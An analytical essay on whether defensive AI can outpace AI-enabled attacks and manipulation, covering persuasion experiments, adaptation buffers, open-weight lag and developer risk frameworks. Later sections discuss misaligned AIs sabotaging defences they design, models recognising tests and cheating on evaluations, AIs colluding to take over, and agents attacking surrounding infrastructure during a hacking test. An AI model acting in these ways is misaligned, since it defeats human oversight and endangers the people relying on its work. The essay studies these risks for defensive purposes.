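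Clinical evidence is still limited. In a 2025 case report, psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that a chatbot was helping her communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot had told her she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Researchers in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, including by worsening delusions. The records probably miss cases because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots. The records also can't show how many of those patients would have become worse without chatbots.

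A person in this state can occasionally become dangerous to others. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which responded approvingly when he said he was an assassin. The chatbot had affected an easily influenced person, but the Queen had her own protection, and police officers stopped him before he reached her.

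### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky used these delusions to challenge people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of harmful AI as long as progress is gradual. In July 2025, in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, he asked where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. It occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

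In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors found they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Their corrected analysis of 2,044 believers gives results of about the same size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

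Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate European group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), found that chatbots also reduced belief in conspiracy theories about health.

The method also works on new theories, before anyone has collected the evidence against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with AI reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100 in both cases and worked better than a list of known facts. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump,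 so the AI relied more on questions and on reminders that missing information is not evidence of a plot. Results one to two months later were mixed. People who had discussed the Kirk assassination were no less likely than others to believe conspiracy theories about a later mass shooting.

These studies are good evidence against the view that AI can only spread false beliefs, but weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view. A conspiracy theory is usually a belief that many people share, while a psychotic delusion is a symptom of illness, and clinicians generally avoid trying to argue patients out of one. The participants also volunteered for the conversation, and someone whose chatbot has told them they are a prophet is unlikely to look for another chatbot that disagrees.

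The most direct remedy is to change the chatbot the person is already using. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. One company could thus improve millions of conversations at once. But the improvement came after the harm, so Yudkowsky is right about the order of events. The research existed in 2024, but nobody had used it to protect the people who needed it.

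The same technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it. The standard version, with safeguards, changed belief almost as much in both directions.

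Developers can make their models less able to spread conspiracy theories. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and remained almost as effective at debunking them. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them and usually argued against them instead. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. As with suppliers of synthetic DNA, one model's refusal gives little protection if an attacker can choose another.

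### A loyal assistant for everyone

Buterin proposes to give everyone an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interests. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have the help of an analyzer almost as capable. He cites an early example from Taiwan, an app that checks messages on the user's phone for suspicious links, fraudulent cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. He also wants information to come from many separate sources, so that no single AI can dominate it.

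The persuasion experiments suggest that such an assistant would help. People cannot check dozens of claims during a conversation and are bad at telling which are false, but an assistant could check them all. It could also slow the conversation down or shorten the other side's messages, which would remove much of AI's advantage over human persuaders.

The conspiracy experiments come closest to a test. After GPT-4o had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and an AI corrected the false claims in a second conversation. In the experiment with the unrestricted model, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

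That second AI had an easy task, because the researchers had already revealed the deception. A real assistant would have to notice the manipulation by itself, before its owner sent the money. Checking facts would not always be enough. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate information, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, because it chose suggestive facts and left out their context.

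### Protecting decision-makers first

Buterin admits that getting such assistants to everyone would be very difficult on the short timeline in *AI 2027*. As a fallback, he would protect the people who make the most important decisions, including politicians, civil servants, and people at some companies, such as programmers. Many of them already consult several AIs.

This suits the danger he has in mind, that an AI convinces society not to defend itself. Such a decision usually needs many officials to agree, so protecting most of them could be enough to stop it.

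Protecting people with AI assistants is much less effective against an attacker who needs only one insider. Suppose 10,000 people have access to something dangerous, and an AI has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading each of them. Without protection, the AI is almost certain to persuade at least one. If perfect assistants protect 9,000 of them, its chance of persuading someone is still about 63%. If they protect 9,900, it is about 10%.

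The people left out may also be the ones whose importance nobody has noticed. A minister is an obvious person to protect, but a maintenance contractor with a master key might be overlooked, and Arup's money depended on an employee in a regional office. Buterin's fallback makes the number of people who need protection manageable, but it removes the weak link only if organizations first identify who can cause great harm alone. They can then also require a second person's approval, which would protect them even where nobody has an assistant.

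Kokotajlo objects instead that no trustworthy analyzer would exist in the world of *AI 2027*. The leading American company's AIs and its Chinese rival's AIs are both misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust the Chinese ones anyway. This is a serious problem when one AI is far ahead of all others, but much less of one when the attacker is a criminal with an open-weight model, because a government or a bank can usually buy a better model.

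## Whether defensive AI arrives in time and can be trusted

A bank with a better AI model than its attackers benefits only if it uses that model for defense before they strike. Supporters of the aggregate measure count all of civilization's defenses, and the same condition applies to each one. It protects a weak target only if someone installs it there before the attacking capability reaches a person or an AI that will use it.

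### The timing condition

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner doubts that anyone could stop dangerous capabilities from spreading indefinitely. Each new leading model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner compares the falling cost to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs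 less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Bernardi and colleagues describe how a society can use the time. It has to identify and assess a risk, choose a response, and then put the response in place and check that it works. Let *r*, *c* and *i* be the time these steps take. Let *B* be the length of the buffer and *h* the extra warning that forecasters give before the capability appears. The defense is ready in time if

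*r* + *c* + *i* < *B* + *h*

Toner suggests two ways to gain time. Developers can delay releasing open models, which increases *B*, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, which increases *h*. Bernardi and colleagues focus more on the left side, where *i* can be very large. For example, society took decades to put measures against smoking in place after people widely understood its harms.

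Owners also install defenses at different times. Suppose that every month, half of the owners who still lack a defense install it. After six months, fewer than 2% lack it, but that is still about 780 of the 50,000 American community water systems. If half of the remaining owners install it every year instead, about 35,000 systems are still unprotected after six months.

Defenders get no buffer if an attacker is the first to have a capability. A spy might steal a model before its release, and a misaligned AI has its own abilities from the start. Toner proposes the buffer as a way to manage misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AIs smarter than people.

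### How long the buffer lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of *B*, because nobody can withdraw or monitor an open model after its release. Researchers have measured the lag in several ways.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI research engineer, looks up when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese report on this work, gives his result for December 3, 2026, when the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI compares overall ability on its own index. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, compares the length of the tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

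AISI and Epoch AI have separately measured hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers models tested up to July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October result for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| What researchers compared | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| Overall scores, December 2026 | About 3 months |
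| Overall scores, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking ability, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The December figure overstates the buffer that defenders had. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released it, so the buffer for that level of overall ability lasted about two months. The lag then grew to 93 days because no better open model followed.

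Other evidence suggests that open models are further behind than their scores imply. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. The best open models also need hardware that most people lack. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and the best open model that runs on a single graphics chip scores far lower. But this barrier is weak, because criminals can rent the hardware, and temporary, because according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

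When the buffer ends, attacks can also become cheaper. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for closed models of similar ability. With another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, it cost just over $1.

### What defenders did with five months

Defenders' head start was running out in 2026 as automated hacking spread. Project Glasswing's early access to Mythos Preview began in April. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports Dario Amodei saying in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three months later, in August.

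Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks on its own. In the paper's simulated tests, GLM-5.3's safeguards failed at least 64% of the time. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

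During the buffer, the defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai then held back its own model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough for a security company to update its products, but few of its customers could replace old equipment in that time.

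Z.ai argues that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have strong defensive tools too, according to Baptista and Chen. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. But an open model reaches a small utility on the same day it reaches criminals, so the utility gets no head start unless someone with early access has already protected it. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

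### A browser update and a ventilation system

Defenders can distribute software fixes quickly enough to benefit from even a short buffer. Mozilla has usually released a new version of Firefox about every four weeks, and most copies update themselves. If Mozilla's engineers find a flaw with the help of a closed model, they can often protect most of Firefox's 200 million users within a month or two.

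Repairing a flaw starts another, much shorter race to get the fix to users before attackers exploit it. Mozilla publishes some fixes in its source code before it sends users the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could steal files and saved passwords from a user who only loaded a web page. Since an open model can already do this, the buffer for this capability is over. Mozilla can protect all its users at once by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

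Improving ventilation in buildings takes far longer. In March 2021, Congress gave American schools about $122 billion to recover from the pandemic, which they could spend on ventilation, among other things. School districts had until September 2024 to commit the money, and the government offered extra time to spend it because contractors and equipment were scarce. The work took years even though schools had funding and the recent pandemic to motivate them.

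| Defense | Time to install | Within 3 months? | Within 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic browser update | 1 to 2 months | Yes | Yes |
| DNA screening under the new US policy | 340 days | No | No |
| New ventilation in schools | 3 years or more | No | No |

Researchers measured these lags on general ability and hacking, so the buffer in biology may be longer or shorter. It may already be gone for some kinds of knowledge, since open models now outscore experts on written virology tests. Installing clean-air equipment in enough buildings to stop even a moderately contagious disease would take about seven years at a rate of a tenth of all buildings each year.

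Unlike software, many physical defenses don't go out of date as AI improves. Governments can therefore start installing air filters and hand-operated switches long before anyone can forecast the exact threat. In the formula, this makes *h* several years long.

Some useful measures require no construction. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into making harmful use harder, reducing the damage it does, and limiting the consequences of that damage. For attacks on infrastructure, the third includes backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. A utility could hold such a drill within weeks, even if its new controllers were years away.

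### Defenders who are six months behind

Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* led to an argument about how far defenders can fall behind without losing. In the discussion under his post, Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with a friendly AI could foil any particular attack, such as a biological one, by preparing countermeasures quickly. But he feared that defenders whose AIs were six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might find a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures.

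Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, even while AIs were rapidly improving other AIs, and at least one of those companies had an aligned AI. He thinks this is unlikely because he expects alignment work to set a company back by more than three months in a race.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought replied that a six-month delay "seems fine", because taking over and building physical infrastructure would both take years. He concluded that people should be less worried about a world where only one company solves alignment, and more reluctant to merge all AI development into a single project.

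Much of the disagreement is about speed. Suppose the attacker and the defender each need 36 months to build what they want, and the defender starts six months late. The defender is five sixths done when the attacker finishes. If advanced robots cut each side's work to six months, the defender is only starting when the attacker finishes.

A six-month lead also matters more when AI improves faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks about twice as long. If the length doubled every month, that model could handle tasks 64 times as long.

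Kokotajlo and Davidson also expect different numbers of independent developers. Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies absorbing, partnering with or crushing their rivals in 2028, which would leave nobody to build the defenses. Davidson's reply works only if at least one capable and trustworthy rival survives.

So far the leading companies have stayed close together. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded, in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is encouraging for Davidson, but it does not show that the companies would stay close if progress became much faster. Public releases also reveal little about models that companies keep for their own use.

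Davidson's argument works best when the attacker also has to build a great deal. An AI trying to defeat national armies needs factories and robots. Kokotajlo has that kind of war in mind when he objects that protecting France's power grid would not be enough, because France would also have to beat a huge robot army. Someone who wants to release a pathogen has to build much less than the defenders, who have to fit out buildings, so slow construction helps the attacker. If the defenders need three years and the attacker needs one, the defenders will be late even with an AI as good as the attacker's.

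### Whether a misaligned AI would build working defenses

Defenses that arrive on time may still fail if the AIs that designed them sabotaged them. Demski pointed out that in *AI 2027* AIs develop all the new defensive technology, and the best AIs are all allied. If a technology would block their takeover, they could choose not to invent it or deliberately produce a poor version. Demski doubted that having even hundreds of leading companies would solve the problem, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data.

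Davidson answered that an AI would risk exposure by deliberately doing bad work. He suggested that a company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses, and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts found a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back.

Kokotajlo thought the AI could easily avoid suspicion by putting visible effort into many worthwhile defenses and neglecting only the ones that would stop it. People disagree about which projects matter most, so a missing project would not prove anything. He compared this to OpenAI's governance. If outside experts listed the ten best reforms for preventing a concentration of power, OpenAI would quite plausibly be carrying out none of them, but there would be no general alarm.

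Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that this depends on who applies the pressure. A few nonprofits would have little effect on OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a large effect. If everyone at an AI company wanted strong defenses, their influence over the AI would be more like the government's influence over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would differ from the situation he had imagined, in which the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees didn't.

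The risk of exposure also depends on how many defenses the AI has to spoil. Suppose each act of sabotage has a 10% chance of being noticed. An AI that has to spoil only one defense goes unnoticed 90% of the time, but one that has to spoil ten separate defenses goes unnoticed only about 35% of the time. Depending on a single defense is therefore dangerous even when that defense looks strong.

People can check some products without trusting the AI that designed them. An engineer can measure the light from a far-UVC lamp or test a filter by blowing particles at it. For software, Carlsmith suggests that AIs could help prove mathematically that code is secure. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Thane Ruthenis objected that a superintelligence could exploit errors in the programs that check such proofs, or predictable mistakes by the people who read them. This worry is serious for a superintelligence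 but less so for a weaker system. Checking finished products also can't reveal a defense that the AI chose not to propose.

### How trustworthy current models are

Davidson's reply relies on testing, and tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, more often than before. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before a model is released. A model that can recognize a test could also behave well only while people are checking its defensive work.

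Irregular found problems of this kind in GLM-5.3, the open model that a small organization might now choose to guard its network. The model cheated to reach correct answers and broke instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that takes shortcuts to pass a test could deliver a defense that passes inspection and fails during an attack. This would leave the utility as exposed as deliberate sabotage would, although the findings are not evidence that the model wants to sabotage anyone.

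Evidence also supports Demski's concern that AIs from different companies could fail in similar ways. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues reported that, on one large set of tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

A second defensive AI adds less protection if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. Suppose each of two AIs misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second AI misses half the attacks the first one misses, 5% get past both.

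Models from different companies do behave differently, however. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote false theories, while three rival models usually complied. Buying defensive models from several companies probably helps, but less than one would expect from the number of companies.

### Relying on AIs to hold back other AIs

Carlsmith sees a further problem with using AIs as guards. At some point, people may have to rely on other powerful AIs to stop any one AI from being able to take over alone. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might require a superintelligent defender, and opposing an army that uses AI might require another army that uses AI. Preventing a unilateral advantage in this way may give the AIs what Carlsmith calls a coordination advantage, meaning enough combined power to take over if they all cooperated.

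This does not follow automatically, because the AIs also have to coordinate, and they may have no unmonitored way to communicate. People can also depend less on AIs that pursue goals of their own by using narrower AI tools, ordinary technology that engineers can verify, and human guards. Carlsmith thinks limiting coordination could be an important protection against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but expects it to be difficult with much more capable ones.

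Finnveden expected that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably join forces and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them would not side with humans and inform on the rest. Humans could offer it a legally binding deal, but AIs planning to break the law could not rely on courts to enforce their promises to one another.

Finnveden supported offering such deals but doubted that people would offer enough. He also thought people would probably become unable to judge competing accusations from very capable AIs. Davidson's idea is more promising for AIs whose evidence people can still check, such as a record showing that another AI tried to copy itself out of a company's servers.

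### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to improve AI safety radically, but human precautions still prevent them from disempowering humanity. These AIs could do alignment research, help people judge risks and make it easier for rival developers to agree on limits. They could also strengthen society's defenses, for example by improving computer security and developing rapid tests for disease.

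The plan is to pause when AIs can do much of the safety work but can't yet take over, and to keep them doing that work at that level for as long as possible. An earlier pause would achieve less because AIs would be less able to use the time to improve safety, and a later one would mean working with AIs that could already take over.

Whether a sweet spot exists depends partly on civilization's weakest complete route to takeover. The two routes in the earlier example took strengths of 40 and 25 to get through. If both lead to takeover, and AIs become useful enough for safety work at a strength of 30, they can already take the easier route, so there is no sweet spot. If defenders first strengthen that route to 40, the sweet spot runs from 30 to 40. Carlsmith similarly notes that better precautions can widen the range, and that AIs can help build them.

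The AIs might do poor work on safety but good work on everything else, which Carlsmith calls differential sabotage. Developers might also fail to get the AIs to use their full abilities, or have too little time and political support. Carlsmith thinks people are right to distrust a developer who races ahead and promises to stop at the last moment. Governments and companies might find restraint easier later if they have practiced it earlier.

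Some people reject the plan more completely. As Carlsmith understands it, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that AIs cannot safely help with alignment until people have made radical progress themselves. That progress might first require technology to enhance human intelligence, and therefore a long global pause.

Even if the AIs are trustworthy, a short pause in the sweet spot would help some targets much more than others. In six months, the AIs might write and test better software for industrial controllers, and companies could deliver it to any equipment that updates automatically. Utilities with older controllers would still be replacing them after the pause ended, while attackers' AIs continued to improve.

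## Which comparison developers and evaluators use

The largest developers publish frameworks with capability thresholds for judging when a model has become too dangerous to handle in the usual way and may need to be paused or restricted. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft. Every threshold compares the model with a baseline, which differs between biology, computer security and loss of control.

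### What the thresholds compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing way of causing severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying these thresholds in September.

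Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. It has no threshold for cyberattacks.

| Developer | Threshold | What it compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High | Help that novices could get from the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, Critical | Experts without the model, or a process that needs people |
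| OpenAI | Cyber, High | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or the work of finding and using flaws |
| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | Hardened targets |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, both levels | OpenAI's researchers and the pace of progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Known biological and chemical weapons | People with basic technical training |
| Anthropic | New biological and chemical weapons | A few hundred leading specialists, in a world with the AI of 2023 |
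| Anthropic | Sabotage by a misaligned AI | Oversight by the organizations that rely on the AI |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Anthropic's own researchers and the earlier pace of progress |

Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* to version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, the framework's thresholds mark where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Version 3.0, from September 2025, based the biological threshold on how much a model helped attackers with low to medium resources. It based the cyber threshold on whether help with high-impact attacks would add severe expected harm, but didn't specify whether the targets were hardened or weak.

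The biological thresholds mostly compare the model with people's skills and largely leave out the defenses that limit how far an outbreak spreads. OpenAI notes that a new pathogen at the Critical level would meet "few available societal safeguards", but this describes the harm and is not part of the test. A model's rating would stay the same even if a country fitted clean-air equipment in every building.

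Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives evaluators more room to consider society's response. It covers weapons that could have consequences at least as bad as those of Covid-19. A pathogen that would cause a disaster on that scale today might not do so in a better-protected world, so an evaluator could take improved defenses into account, though the policy doesn't require it.

For loss of control, the relevant defenses are mostly inside the AI companies. An AI meets Anthropic's sabotage threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe. It does not have to be capable of taking over. For now, Anthropic thinks the threshold applies mainly to AIs that could manipulate how a company trains their successors or judges their safety. The threshold is much closer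 to the weakest-link measure than to Carlsmith's unilateral advantage, because one compromised company may be enough.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that the company's monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. OpenAI has no formal threshold for an AI that copies itself, resists shutdown or undermines its safeguards. It treats these as research categories, but it requires a separate report on safeguards against misalignment for a model rated High or Critical in another area.

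The place of persuasion is less settled. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, partly because it thought many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. OpenAI brought the risk back, as harmful manipulation, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements.

### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI still refers to hardened targets in its definition of a Critical rating. A model qualifies if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

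The High level is broader and applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI says a model could do this by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations.

Suppose 1,000 organizations run critical systems. One hundred are hardened and take 80 units of skill to breach, while the other 900 have neglected their defenses and take 40. A model with a skill of 60 can breach the 900 neglected ones but none of the hardened ones, so it does not meet the Critical threshold.

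A system that automates attacks on 900 organizations might not clearly meet the High threshold either. If it gets in with default passwords, it hasn't beaten a reasonably hardened target or discovered a software flaw. An evaluator could still rate it High, depending on how they read the general condition, because automating these attacks would remove a bottleneck to scaling. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It adds that AI might greatly help human attackers before it automates their work.

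OpenAI could reply that breaking into neglected organizations rarely causes severe harm by its definition. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, a twentieth of $200 billion. But if each breach cost its victim $20 million, 10,000 breaches would add up to $200 billion, and none of the victims would have to be hardened.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym compromised Hugging Face's real systems, although OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later test of whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the original incident. Hugging Face is not a critical target in the sense of this dispute, but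 the case suggests that a model's rating is a poor guide to which organizations it can breach.

### Marginal risk

Developers also use a third comparison, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that from tools already available. A model that could disable a thousand water utilities poses little marginal risk if criminals can already download another model that can do the same.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. For new biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Neither baseline changes when a rival releases a stronger model.

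With a moving baseline, like the one Reflection AI used for Beam, small increases can add up. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and each new model multiplies it by 1.1. After *n* releases the chance is

1% × 1.1^*n*

The twentieth release raises the risk from about 6.1% to 6.7%. A developer might call that increase small, but the risk is now almost seven times the original 1%. A rule that compared every model with that original level, and called for action when the risk had doubled, would have flagged the eighth release.

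Marginal risk can also be zero for every developer at once. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% if every capable model has good safeguards and 5% if attackers can get even one without them. Three companies release comparable models with no safeguards. Any one of them can correctly say that adding safeguards to its own model would not lower the risk, because attackers would use the other two. If all three added good safeguards, the risk would fall to 1%.

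This is a serious argument for joint rules, but it also explains why a company might refuse to act alone, because its safeguards could drive away customers without making anyone safer. The argument works only if the models are interchangeable for an attacker, and a slightly better model may make a difficult attack possible.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

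The last condition still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards substantially. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 20%, OpenAI could cut its own rate to 30% and still be more protective. Whether the clause prevents a race to the bottom therefore depends mainly on the judgment about overall risk, and the rival's release has already raised that risk.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused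 while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticizes Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow or stop, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic partly replaced that commitment with disclosure requirements. If it proceeds partly because its marginal risk is low, even though the industry's total risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If low marginal risk is a major reason for proceeding, both the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

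Some of Anthropic's remaining commitments become stricter when rivals are careful or far behind. If Anthropic has a model that could automate its research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will match them, again delaying if necessary. If at least one close rival has weak protections, Anthropic says it may still pause but does not promise to.

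In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google also said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

Attackers can choose the least protected model, and all these clauses address that problem. But the clauses also let one careless developer weaken the case for precautions everywhere else.

### The European code and California's law

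The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The act defines systemic risk by its effects, such as serious, potentially widespread harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. The code requires signatories to consider four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

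The wording on cyberattacks includes attacks on critical infrastructure and does not require the target to be hardened. A model adds to the risk if it makes large, sophisticated attacks much easier to attempt or much more damaging. The 900 neglected organizations in the example would therefore count. For manipulation, the code mentions both large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, so it covers cases that depend on the public's combined resistance as well as those that depend on one person.

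The code also lists the offense-defense balance and the vulnerability of particular groups among the factors that can affect systemic risk. These factors come closest to accounting for society's readiness. But the code leaves developers to define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so two companies could weigh defenses very differently.

The code also allows a limited form of marginal comparison. A developer may do less testing if its model is no more dangerous than a reference model that was already on the market before the code appeared, or whose risks the developer has fully assessed and found acceptable. The new model's scores on relevant tests can't exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin. This makes it hard to justify a large increase in danger through a series of small ones.

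California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, uses a different baseline. It excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, but the other source can't be another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's dangerous answers by pointing to a rival's. The law treats harm as catastrophic if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far lower than OpenAI's for severe harm, but thousands of separate breaches of small utilities might not count as one incident.

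Neither the code nor the law has a capability threshold that rises when society becomes better prepared or falls when an important group of defenders is found to be vulnerable.

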